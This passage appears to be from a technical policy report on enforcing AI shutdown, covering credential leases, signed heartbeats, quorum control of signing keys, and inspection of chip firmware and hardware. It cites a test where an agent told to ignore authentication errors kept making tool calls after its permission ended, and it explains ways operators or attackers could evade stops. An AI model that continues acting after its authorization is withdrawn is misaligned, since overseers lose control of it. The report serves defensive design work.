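*Amulet* (2025) comes closer to supporting expiry dates. A trusted execution environment on the user's device decrypts the weights, scrambles them and passes them to an unprotected graphics processor. Every request goes through the trusted environment, which masks the input and unmasks the result. A builder could make the environment stop processing requests when a lease ended, leaving only scrambled weights on the graphics processor. The scrambling would then have to withstand someone who could study those weights for years.

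Researchers also train networks to resist later modification, so that people who download the weights can't easily retrain them for a harmful task or remove their safeguards. This may help preserve a published model's safeguards, but it can't serve as an expiry date or shutdown trigger, because the unmodified model would keep running even if the method worked perfectly.

### Credentials that lapse unless somebody renews them

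A lease on credentials doesn't depend on the weights staying secret. The agent in the rented hall needs a cloud account to get more computing power, permission to use the network gateway, a payment account, and access tokens for clients' servers. If each of these expires within minutes unless the authorizer renews it, the agent can act for only a few minutes after renewals stop.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes tokens that last five minutes by default and permit one action on one resource. An agent with a longer task can renew its token before it expires, but only a limited number of times. Each token is tied to a private key that the agent holds, so a stolen token is useless without the key.

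The resource an agent is trying to use has to enforce the expiry, because an agent that checks its own credentials may ignore the result. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) gave an agent a malicious instruction to disregard authentication errors and keep working. With safeguards only in its own software, the agent made 20 more tool calls after its permission ended. When the tools checked its credentials, the agent made ten attempts to continue, and all of them failed. Axios reports that Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch also works by blocking the credentials an agent needs.

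The verifier therefore needs to know who controls each resource. A bank or a client can refuse the agent even if the company objects. But the company owns the network gateway in the hall, and its administrators could switch off the check, so a lease enforced there gives little assurance against an evasive operator. The agent could also keep computing inside the hall after all its outside credentials had lapsed. Preventing that would require a lease on the weights or a chip licence.

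### Heartbeats for agents and sub-agents

A heartbeat is a short signed message, sent at regular intervals, that keeps credentials valid. In Deochake's design, a parent agent that assigns work to sub-agents signs one every ten seconds. Each sub-agent attaches the latest heartbeat to its requests, and the resource receiving them accepts that heartbeat for 30 seconds. The resource needs only the parent's public key and a clock, so nobody has to deliver a stop command. A sub-agent can continue for at most 40 seconds after the last heartbeat (Deochake measured 39.2 seconds), because the resource measures a heartbeat's age in whole ten-second intervals and can therefore underestimate it by up to ten seconds.

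The regulator should sign the first heartbeat in a shutdown trigger's chain, because otherwise a company could keep its own parent agent running.

Deochake also tested the design with five agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, using a 20-second limit. After the parent stopped, they made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then lost access. With ordinary one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in the 44.7 seconds of the test and could have continued for almost an hour. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the one-hour tokens would have allowed roughly 14,000 calls.

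The 48 calls could still do damage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting how many operations a credential permits, because a fast agent can do a lot before the credential expires. If each credential had allowed ten calls per agent, the five agents could have made at most 50 calls, even with a much later expiry, unless someone renewed the credentials.

In a larger test, stopping the top agent in a four-level hierarchy cut off all 48 agents below it within 16 seconds, against a limit of 20. One smaller test took 8.16 seconds, just over its 8-second limit. Deochake ran the tests on a workstation with simulated network faults, so they are good evidence that the protocol works as designed but weaker evidence of its reliability across real data centres.

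The limit also depends on the resource's clock. The 40-second window grew to 70 seconds when that clock ran 30 seconds slow and fell to zero when it ran 30 seconds fast, which put legitimate agents at risk of losing access. Ordinary drift is manageable, since an uncorrected quartz clock drifts only about 1.7 seconds a day. Deliberate changes are harder, because an administrator who can keep setting the clock back can make the resource accept an old heartbeat indefinitely. The verifier should check who can set the clock and what happens if the clock loses contact with its time source.

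### False stops and shared outages

A heartbeat can also stop an agent that has done nothing wrong. Suppose 1,000 agents each receive one heartbeat a minute, the network loses 1% of heartbeats independently, and an agent stops after three misses in a row:

*chance of three misses in a row = 0.01<sup>3</sup> = 1 in a million*

*false stops per agent = 525,600 minutes a year / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.5 a year*

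Each agent would stop wrongly about once every two years, or about 500 times a year across all 1,000 agents. Waiting for a fourth miss would reduce that to about five a year, but agents would run for one more minute after the regulator withdrew permission.

In real networks, missed heartbeats are rarely independent, because a fault that blocks one often blocks the next. Suppose the average loss rate is still 1%, but half of all misses are followed by another. Each agent would then stop wrongly about 660 times a year, or nearly twice a day.

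An outage shared by all the agents is worse still. A single 20-minute failure of the regulator's heartbeat server would stop all 1,000 agents, which is twice as many false stops as random loss causes in a year. With four such outages a year, the totals would be:

| Misses in a row before a stop | False stops a year from independent loss | False stops a year from four 20-minute outages |
|---|---|---|
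| 3 | about 500 | 4,000 |
| 4 | about 5 | 4,000 |
| 5 | about 0.05 | 4,000 |
| 30 | practically none | none |

Sending every heartbeat by two independent routes would almost eliminate stops caused by random loss, but it would not help if both routes started at a server that had failed. In Deochake's simulations, 100 agents passed heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded them to only three others, about 11 agents sat in parts of the network that no heartbeat could reach, so about 11% of legitimate requests failed, whatever the rate of random loss. When each agent forwarded them to five others, no requests failed. Deochake has not tested the design against real outages that disable a whole group of data centres.

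The tolerance should therefore depend mainly on how long outages last. A regulator who wanted systems to keep running through 20-minute outages could allow 30 missed heartbeats, but this would add 30 minutes to the stopping time. Heartbeats signed in advance also lengthen the stopping time, just as saved chip licences do. The verifier should ask for the heartbeat service's outage history, count any heartbeats signed in advance, and look for components that all the routes share.

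The same problem affects leased weights. Under Nvidia's acceptance tests, a workload should stay locked when the key server is unavailable. With the one-hour leases in the rented hall, an outage of more than 75 minutes would stop every copy.

A false stop does less harm if the agent can resume easily. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes suspended agents from retired ones. An agent that missed its heartbeats could be suspended until the heartbeats resumed, while one the regulator ordered to stop would be retired and need a new authorization.

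### Unfinished work and separate credentials

An agent's credentials can expire without cancelling work it has already scheduled. If the agent schedules a software installation on a client's server for midnight and its credentials expire at 11 p.m., the installation can still run, because the server accepted the job while the credentials were valid and may not check them again.

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case where the controller has received confirmation of a cancellation, revoked the agent's token and seen its process exit, yet a job in another company's queue can still take effect. They propose a fence at each resource that rejects any new action relying on the withdrawn permission, including jobs already queued. Each resource then signs a record of what it accepted before the fence, and these records must include messages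 in transit between resources. Work that also has a separate, valid authorization can continue.

Zhu and Wang's software matched the expected result in all 17 test cases. Late jobs took effect in the two runs that relied only on cancellation and in one that withdrew permission without a fence. The resource rejected late jobs in both runs with a fence and in tests involving a restart and an outdated process. Zhu and Wang did not connect the method to real service providers, so it still needs a trial on commercial systems.

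When an agent's credentials expire, any copy that shares them also loses access, but a copy with its own credentials may not. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), secure hardware holds each agent's private key, and a counter rises with every login. If a login with a cloned credential has a count no higher than the last one, the resource revokes the credential. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Nvidia's OpenShell, a system for running agents in sandboxes, issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones when a sandbox restarts.

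Neither method detects a copy that gets a new credential from a different issuer. Sub-agents can be just as hard to trace, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation along a chain of delegated credentials a largely unsolved problem. The verifier therefore needs a list of every issuer that could give the agent or its sub-agents access, and every resource that would accept those credentials. The verifier should then withdraw permission in a test and confirm that each resource refuses both new requests and jobs already in its queue.

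Some resources cannot be checked. Zhu and Wang's method labels such a case "indeterminate", and a timeout can't change that result to a successful shutdown. Likewise, a certificate for the rented hall should list any client server or outside service whose queue the laboratory could not inspect, and exclude it from the claim that the agent has stopped.

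## Deciding who holds the keys and preventing wrongful shutdowns

Chip licences, leases and heartbeats all depend on a signature, so whoever holds the signing key decides whether the agent runs. That party could refuse permission for a bad reason, grant it corruptly, lose the key, or let a thief copy it. In a dead-man design, the chips stop if the key holder refuses permission or loses the key, but keep running if permission is granted corruptly or a thief uses a copied key. Petrie does not specify the authorizer in the 2025 chip design, and mentions only domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as options.

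### Who could be the authorizer

The manufacturer is the most convenient choice to hold the keys, because it already signs its chips' firmware. But it could cut off a customer over an unpaid bill or under pressure from its home government, and a thief who stole its key could unlock chips all over the world. It also has a financial incentive to be too lenient in its approvals. *The Chip Security Act*, in which the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends a bill on tracking chips, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable.

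The operator would rarely stop its own agent by mistake, but its permission gives an outsider no assurance. The operator is a poor choice of keyholder even as one signer among several. If the operator of the rented hall holds one of five keys and three signatures are enough, it can evade a shutdown with the help of only two other keyholders.

A regulator has no chip sales to lose and usually answers to courts. It could still withhold licences for political reasons, as critics of the AI Kill Switch Act fear, and foreign buyers would have little reason to trust it.

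If a group of states holds the keys, nobody has to trust a single government with them. Ansari notes that requiring approval from all or most of a set of governments could reduce any one party's control over a kill capability. But groups are slow, and one member might refuse to sign until the others make an unrelated concession.

### The arithmetic of a quorum

A quorum divides the decision among several key holders so that none can approve anything alone. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the Petrie and Aarne study, describes a procedure for firmware updates that would work equally well for licences. The chip stores a public key for each authorized signer. When a signed file arrives, the chip ignores signatures from unauthorized signers and repeat signatures from the same holder. It checks the rest one at a time and accepts the file once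 it has counted enough valid signatures.

Suppose five bodies hold keys for the rented hall, any three can renew a licence, and each is unavailable 5% of the time. A renewal fails if three, four or five of them are unavailable at once:

*10 × 0.05<sup>3</sup> × 0.95<sup>2</sup> + 5 × 0.05<sup>4</sup> × 0.95 + 0.05<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.12%*

With daily licences, that is about one failure every two and a half years. Changing the number of signatures changes the result a great deal:

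| Signatures needed out of 5 | Chance that a renewal fails | Failures a year with daily renewal | Holders needed for a corrupt approval | Holders needed to block a renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003% | practically none | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.01 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 23% | 83 | 5 | 1 |

A higher quorum makes corrupt approval harder, but in a dead-man design it also makes accidental shutdown more likely and hostile shutdown easier. The last two columns always add up to six, one more than the number of holders, so strengthening both protections requires more holders. With seven holders and a quorum of four, corrupt approval and a blockade each take four people, and the chance of a failed renewal falls to 0.02%.

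These figures assume that the holders fail independently. If a fault in software they all use takes every holder offline for one renewal in a thousand, the failure rate rises from 0.12% to 0.22% with five holders and from 0.02% to 0.12% with seven. The extra holders then help much less than the table suggests, which is a reason to choose holders in different countries who use signing equipment from different suppliers.

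Even experts can choose the wrong quorum. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, the field's main academic society, divided the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. Schneier (2025) reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee lost his share, so the association had to void the election and rerun it with a quorum of two. The new quorum protects against one lost share, but it also lets two trustees collude, which the original rule was designed to prevent. A commenter on the post suggested requiring three of five trustees, which would tolerate two lost shares and still prevent any two trustees from decrypting the result on their own.

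A quorum also works only if its members make real decisions. With 10,000 security blocks on each of the hall's 1,000 chips, three holders would have to produce 30 million signatures at every renewal, far too many for anyone to read. Each holder would instead approve a short instruction, such as renewing 1,000 listed chips until midnight, and a machine would generate the signatures. The verifier should check that each holder has its own machine and its own source of information about the hall, because five machines controlled by one office would amount to a single key holder.

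### Backups, batches and time to recover

Petrie would protect against lost keys by storing encrypted backups in several places, using hardware security modules, which are devices that sign messages without revealing the key. But each extra copy also gives thieves another chance to steal the key. If each of three copies has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year and a 1% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing all three is one in a million, but the chance that a thief gets at least one is about 3%.

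That 3% would be alarming for a sole authorizer. With five holders who each keep three copies, a thief has to rob at least three holders, and the chance of that is about one in 4,000 if the thefts are independent. A quorum therefore makes it much safer to keep backups.

Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a single theft. If a million chips were divided into 100 batches, one stolen key would free 10,000 of them. That is still the scale of unauthorized use the design is meant to prevent, so batches of 1,000 chips would be better. This helps only if the keys are stored separately, since a thief who broke into a vault containing all 1,000 keys could free every chip.

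Permanently losing a key would be especially serious in that design because the matching public key is part of the circuit. Nobody could install a replacement, so every chip in the batch would stop when its last licence ran out. A design that stores its list of signers in updatable firmware could replace a lost key if enough of the other holders could still sign.

Licences should last long enough to cover the slowest recovery, which may depend on people rather than network repairs. A satellite connection, for instance, might replace a broken network link within hours, but opening a vault, restoring a backup and assembling a quorum could take three days. The one-day licences in the rented hall would expire long before then. The regulator could keep a second signing site ready, or accept longer licences, which would lengthen the stopping time.

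For isolated data centres, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests delivering licences through data diodes, which carry data in only one direction, so that frequent renewals don't create a route for leaks. This suits licences that the authorizer can issue without hearing from the chip, but Petrie's security blocks have to send out a nonce first, so they would need a separate outgoing channel.

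### What should keep running during a stop

A correctly authorized stop can still do harm. If a hospital runs its scan-reading model on 20 of the hall's 1,000 chips, halting the whole hall to stop the agent would also halt the hospital's work. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a full-chip kill switch is too drastic because other work shares the machines and not every threat needs a complete halt. It proposes hardware that normally runs AI at full speed and limits it by degrees when necessary, through controls the model can't reach.

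Throttling is useful when the regulator is unsure whether an alarm is real, but it would slow the hospital's model along with the agent if the two shared chips. Running them on separate chips works better. The 20 hospital chips could have their own key and month-long licences, on condition that they run only the scan-reading model. The verifier would have to check that condition carefully, because an operator could otherwise avoid the agent's shorter licences by moving it onto those chips.

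Petrie and colleagues propose a more general solution, a "baseline ruleset" that restricts what a chip can do after its licence expires. The ruleset could still allow any computation in a small cluster with little outside bandwidth, or particular workloads that an authority has permanently approved as safe. They compare it to a bill of rights because no later decision could take these permissions away.

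The permanence is also a weakness, because the authorizer couldn't force a correction if somebody discovered years later that an approved model is dangerous or that a flaw in the baseline lets other programs through. The baseline also has to be strict enough to stop the agent. A cluster too small to train a large model may still be large enough to run a hacking agent, so a short list of approved workloads would suit the rented hall better than a limit on cluster size.

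### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In 2025, Nvidia published the fullest industry argument against shutdown hardware. The Decoder's *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer.

Nvidia argues that any control able to disable chips without the user's knowledge and consent is a vulnerability, whatever its purpose, because hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit it. Good security relies on "defense in depth", meaning overlapping safeguards, so that no single weakness can bring down the system. A hardwired kill switch would introduce such a weakness. When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in processors, governments and companies worked to remove them, and companies are legally expected to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them.

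The historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It gave the government access through key escrow, in which officials hold copies of the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and Nvidia objects that the design also created a central target for attackers and made people trust the product less.

Nvidia also rejects the comparison with features that let owners find or wipe their phones remotely, because those are optional software under the user's control. It compares a mandatory switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It says an unexpected stop could be dangerous in uses such as MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and warns that mandatory switches would damage trust in American technology.

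Parts of this case are strong, particularly against a secret stop command protected by one key. The proposals for multi-party control differ from such a command in two ways. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source and auditable, so buyers would know about the mechanism and outside researchers could look for flaws before deployment. They also allow for licences that need signatures from one, most or all of a set of governments.

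*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a third part of the same study, describes a version designed to prevent wrongful shutdown. A licence from any one of several major states would keep the chips running, so they would stop only if all of those states withheld one. This answers the parking-brake objection well. But it corresponds to the top row of the quorum table, where one corrupt holder can keep the chips running, and a state could always renew its own companies' licences. The design suits a trigger whose worst failure is political abuse better than one meant to stop a dangerous agent.

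Quorum control therefore answers the single-point objection for keys, because nobody could unlock or disable the hall's chips by stealing one key or bribing one official. It doesn't protect against a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures, since an attacker who can skip the check doesn't need signatures. Hackers could also stop the chips without stealing any keys, by knocking three of the five signing services offline and waiting for the licences to expire. Longer licences are a better defence against this than a higher quorum, which would make the attack easier.

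The consent objection is harder to solve through engineering. A published expiry date removes the secrecy, but the owner still can't switch the mechanism off, because it exists to constrain the owner. Someone who thinks buyers should have full control of their chips will object to any quorum. Nvidia's practice has moved a little on this point. CBS News reported that the company now requires some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, which is software and was previously optional for them.

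A quorum might not restore buyers' trust either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites researcher Lennart Heim's observation that even allied countries might avoid chips with a remote off-switch, for fear of depending on whoever controls it. Besides multilateral approval, the paper recommends recording every licence and enforcement action in a tamper-evident log open to independent audit, and letting the rules lapse unless governments reauthorize them. A log would show who had signed, which should make key holders more careful, but it can't prevent a wrongful shutdown. In a dead-man design, the log should also record refusals to sign, because a holder can stop the chips by doing nothing.

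As for hospitals and radar, Aarne and Petrie would restrict enforcement to specialized AI chips and keep it off personal devices, which would exclude many of the products on Nvidia's list. A hospital that rents data-centre chips would still be covered, so protecting it would require separate keys and approved workloads.

### Chinese suspicions about Nvidia's chips

China's internet regulator raised the possibility of a hidden off-switch shortly before Nvidia published its argument. On 31 July 2025 it summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and asked it to explain "backdoor safety risks" and hand over supporting documents. The regulator said American AI experts had disclosed that tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies for Nvidia chips were mature (China Daily, 2025). US lawmakers had already called for tracking functions in exported chips. In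 a statement to the Associated Press, Nvidia denied having any such backdoor (Fortune, 2025).

A technology's maturity doesn't show that the H20 contains it. But a denial from the manufacturer is also weak evidence, because a verifier shouldn't have to accept that kind of assurance from an operator. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia's later work on location software drew similar questions from the regulator, even though customers would install it voluntarily.

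Key custody can't settle this dispute, because a quorum controls the documented licence mechanism and the Chinese worry is about an undocumented one, which only inspection could find. For rival blocs that don't trust each other's hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. Neither side could then secretly grant itself permission. But hostile shutdown would be easier, since either side could stop the chips by making its processor give a wrong output.

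### What the Chip Security Act says about kill switches

The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, became part of this argument although it would not give anyone the power to stop a chip. Infobae notes that if a chip turned up in the wrong country, the Act would only let officials know where it was. Companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a location signal. The signal method locates a chip to within about 50 miles by timing a message to and from it, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says a software update could add this method to existing chips.

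Critics worried about the further measures that the bill told officials to study, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out could include a kill switch. Supporters respond that, under the bill's clause on kill switches, the Act may not be interpreted as requiring any mechanism that hinders a chip's function.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls this clause an explicit ban, which overstates it. The clause stops officials from using this Act to demand a kill switch. It doesn't prevent a manufacturer from building one or a later law from requiring one, as Representative Foster's planned licensing bill would. The group also quotes Nvidia as accepting that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but omits the word "optional" from the start of Nvidia's sentence. The omission matters because the bill would make location checks compulsory.

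The group is more convincing on the Clipper Chip. It argues that location checks need no new hardware, can't read anyone's data, and use a public process instead of a classified one. A shutdown licence can't read anyone's data either, and its process is also public if its design is published. But Petrie's 2025 version does need new hardware, and a shutdown licence, unlike a location check, is meant to affect how the chip operates. The group's replies therefore only partly defend a shutdown trigger.

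The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, listed it among three chip bills expected to join the Senate's version of the annual defence package. Eastland reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the three bills in the final package. Congress still has to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

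### Changing the rules after deployment

Rules written before deployment will need changes, if only to fix mistakes. Under the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee proposals, a secured "guarantee processor" beside each AI chip enforces a set of rules and accepts new ones only with the right signatures. In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, every member of a small group of approvers has to sign. The approvers would probably be major states or blocs, and the factory would load their public keys during assembly. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

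Requiring unanimity prevents any state from imposing a rule that mainly hurts another, but it also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide whether anyone gets a rule against it.

Each ruleset would last for a limited time, perhaps three months, after which the chip locks unless it has received a new one. Suppose three blocs sign a ruleset and one later rejects the proposed replacement. When the ruleset expired, every chip would lock, including those of the two blocs that had agreed. A bloc that had secretly found a way around the locks could deliberately reject a replacement and leave its rivals without working chips. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. Two blocs could then keep all the chips running under the old rules.

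If one signature were enough for an extension, a bloc could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with only three blocs, two could collude to coerce the third. Attestation would reveal chips running old rules, except for any that their owner claimed to have lost in transit. Another remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot sign two conflicting versions, though nobody has worked out the details.

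States could vote instead. Aarne and Petrie write that a state can block a rule alone if it holds *n* − *k* of the *n* votes, where *k* votes are needed to pass it, but it needs one more. If a rule needs seven of ten votes, the others can still pass it against a state with three votes, so a state needs four to block it. Major states would probably insist on having enough votes to block rules alone, which would in effect restore the veto.

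The level of consent required can vary with the type of change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within an agreed range. Changing who signs future updates should require the highest threshold, because a group that gained control of a quorum once could use it to remove the other signers.

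The chip's owner can refuse a rule change only if firmware updates are voluntary. An authorizer can make them compulsory by stating a minimum firmware version in each licence, so that a chip with older rules can't use the licence. The operator can then delay a change only until the current licence runs out. Promising never to make certain changes is harder, because the restriction has to be built into a part of the chip that nobody can alter, and any mistake in that part is permanent.

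The verifier has to examine the update keys as closely as the licence keys. If licences for the rented hall need three of five signatures, but the manufacturer alone can sign new firmware, the manufacturer can remove the licence check without asking any of the five signatories. An attacker would target the manufacturer's key first, and the three-signature rule would not make the hall any more secure.

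## Inspecting the mechanism before deployment

Dividing the signing keys among five holders achieves nothing if the chips can run without checking the signatures. The laboratory can't rule that out by observing that the chips work correctly, so it has to examine how the manufacturer designed and built them. It reads the design, proves that the small part controlling the shutdown is correct, matches the firmware to its source code, compares finished chips with the design, and checks that every device in the rented hall has the mechanism.

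### Reading the design

The laboratory needs the firmware's source code and the hardware description from which engineers produce the chip's layout. Makers of security chips have usually kept both secret. According to *SYNFI* (2022), a paper on analysing such a chip for faults before manufacture, OpenTitan was the first open-source root of trust, a component that checks a machine's firmware at start-up. OpenTitan now ships in Chromebooks, and Caliptra, another open design, is built into data-centre processors. Both verify signatures, protect keys and reject outdated firmware, as a licensed chip must, though neither is a shutdown trigger.

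Publishing a design lets outsiders look for mistakes. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, used AI agents to search Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related firmware project, OpenPRoT. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, although 37 of them came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and may include duplicates. Five of the 64 were in OpenTitan's hardware description. Once a chip has been made, no update can repair errors in its hardware or in the boot code fixed at the factory.

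Many of these bugs never cause a crash. Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had the necessary privileges. A licensed chip with a similar bug might let the operator's software refill the allowance. It would still pass every test that didn't send the refill command. The reviewer therefore has to know which parts of the system each component should trust.

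The reviewer also has to recognise protections that look like mistakes. OpenTitan's firmware stores "true" and "false" as 1849 and 468 instead of 1 and 0. The two numbers differ in eight bits, so an attacker who flips one bit with a voltage pulse can't turn a refusal into an approval.

AI review is cheap but incomplete. One scan of Caliptra's main operating firmware with MacDonald and colleagues' full system cost about $8 to $180 on average, depending on the model. When they tested their system on 34 known Caliptra bugs, the better of two models found 17. Many of the bugs that both models missed involved outside specifications or protections that must survive a restart, as a licence counter must. Results also varied between scans. Of the 25 distinct issues that five scans reported, 16 appeared in only one, so a single clean scan is weak evidence that the firmware has no bugs.

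Caliptra maintainers agreed on whether a finding was a bug only 51% of the time across 56 findings that more than one of them reviewed. They disagreed largely because one maintainer gave less weight to missing safeguards that an attacker could not exploit alone. The laboratory and the manufacturer should agree on what counts as a bug before the review, when neither knows which findings that decision will affect.

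### Proving the part that controls the shutdown

Testing covers some of the situations a chip can get into, whereas formal verification uses a computer to prove a statement about all of them. For a licence check, the most important statement is:

*in every state the chip can reach, if allowance = 0, then work = off*

The proof can work by induction. The chip powers on with no allowance and work switched off, so the statement is true at the start. The software then checks that no single step leads from a state where the statement is true to one where it is false. This avoids listing every state, which would be impractical because a 64-bit allowance alone has about 18 billion billion possible values. If the check fails, the software produces a counterexample, a sequence of events for the engineers to examine.

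A proof covers only the statement it proves. Suppose a chip stores its allowance as an 8-bit number, from 0 to 255, and always performs two operations at a time. When the allowance is 1, subtracting 2 gives −1, which the counter stores as 255. The allowance then falls through the odd numbers to 1 and returns to 255, so the chip runs forever without its allowance reaching zero, and the statement above is still true. The laboratory also has to prove that total work never exceeds the total licensed, that the allowance rises only after a valid signature, and that no nonce works twice.

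*Security Properties for Open-Source Hardware Designs* (2024) finds that formal statements of security properties are scarce and hard to write, although open designs and verification tools are plentiful. The laboratory should ask for the list of properties as well as the proofs, and check the list for omissions.

Researchers have already formally verified a mechanism similar to a shutdown trigger on the MSP430, a simple microcontroller. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) adds a circuit to the chip that guarantees a piece of trusted code will run when a chosen event occurs, even if an attacker controls all the other software. The event can be a timer running out, a sensor reading or a network message. The circuit monitors the processor's signals and resets the chip if other software tries to change the trigger's settings, switch off the interrupts it relies on, or interfere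 with the trusted code. After a reset, the trusted code runs before any other application.

The proof had two stages. Software first checked that the 484-line hardware description obeyed seven rules, which took 3.1 seconds on a desktop computer. A second program then proved that the rules together imply the guarantee. The circuit added 2.3% to the chip's logic and 4.8% to its registers. If the trusted code were a licence check and the triggering event were a timer, the design would be a dead-man switch that malicious software could not turn off.

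The proof has limits that matter for the rented hall. It shows only that the trusted code will *eventually* run, not how soon, so it could not by itself support a requirement to stop within 25 hours. It assumes that the processor follows its specification, that the trusted code has no errors, and that nobody attacks the chip physically. An MSP430 is also tiny compared with an AI chip, so the shutdown logic needs to be small and separate enough to prove correct. Petrie's security blocks suit this approach because one proof covers every identical copy, but the laboratory would still have to check how the blocks connect to the rest of the chip.

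A proof of a licence check would also have to assume that nobody can forge signatures, that the random-number generator is really random, and that the factory built what the description specifies. Open designs make such proofs easier for outsiders to check, but don't guarantee that anyone has done so. The newly confirmed bugs in Caliptra and OpenTitan mean that any existing proofs about them don't cover all the security rules those projects are supposed to enforce.

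### Matching the firmware to its source

The source code that the laboratory reviews is not what the chip runs. A compiler translates it into machine code, and a manufacturer could show the laboratory one version and ship another. A reproducible build exposes the substitution:

1. The manufacturer hands over the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and other tools, and the build instructions.
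2. The laboratory builds the firmware on its own computers.
3. It removes the manufacturer's signature from the shipped firmware, since only the manufacturer can produce that part.
4. It compares the two files bit by bit.

A single difference makes the match fail, so the manufacturer has to remove harmless variations such as the build date. Package managers that hold every tool at a set version help with this. MacDonald and colleagues used one, Nix, to make their test builds repeatable on different computers.

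If the compiler secretly inserts a bypass, it would do so in both builds, and the files would still match. Even a compiler that hasn't been tampered with might remove a safeguard, such as a repeated check, as redundant. The laboratory should therefore get the compiler from an independent source and read the machine code for the licence check, which is feasible if that part is small.

The laboratory still has to confirm that the chips contain the file that matched. In Caliptra, each stage of the start-up process computes a fingerprint of the next stage before running it. The chip combines these fingerprints with a secret unique to the device to derive its signing keys, so different firmware produces different keys. The laboratory can calculate the expected fingerprint from its own build and compare it with the chip's signed report. The boot code in the chip's permanent memory starts this process,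 so the laboratory has to check that code another way, such as by physically examining the chip.

### Comparing the chips with the design

Most companies that design chips send the plans to another company's factory, where someone could alter them to add a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious change to a circuit. To look for one, inspectors can destroy a chip by dissolving and grinding away part of it, then photograph its lowest layers with an electron microscope and compare the photographs with the plans.

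Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes the best-known public test of this method, from 2023. The researchers used four chips, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations (smaller numbers mean newer chips with finer features). They couldn't alter finished chips, so one researcher made 40 small changes to the plans, and the others looked for mismatches between the plans and the chips without knowing what the changes were or where. They found 37 of the changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small logic circuits from which designers assemble a chip. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

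The researchers hoped that cleaner, sharper images would close the gap. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the photographs and found that image quality was only part of the problem. They compared the original method with a new one that identifies cells by the positions of their vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Their comparison covers the 24 changes that replaced one cell with another:

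| Chip generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method found every replacement, but the original experiment had not used the hardest ones, where the two cells do different jobs but have identical via patterns. The 28 nm cell library contains five such pairs, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries contain one each. In most pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other. Dorschel and colleagues designed a version of a small processor in which swapping two 28 nm cells made it treat every program as fully privileged. They never manufactured it, but photographs of those cells suggest that inspectors would not have noticed the swap. A licence check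 also ends in a yes-or-no signal, so a similar swap might make it accept every licence.

Designers can remedy this by excluding the troublesome cell types early. Excluding nine types from the 28 nm processor increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker at the factory could still use those cells, but they would no longer resemble anything in the plans. The laboratory should make this exclusion a condition of certification, since designers cannot remove the cells from a finished chip.

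This defence covers only swapped cells. A factory could also alter the chemical treatment of individual transistors, which ordinary microscope images don't reveal. Current AI chips are several generations beyond 28 nm, and Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. The signature circuits in 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks contain about 90 million logic gates, so at the 2023 rate of about one false alarm per 3,000 cells, inspectors would have to check about 30,000 false alarms by hand for a single chip.

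### How many chips to destroy

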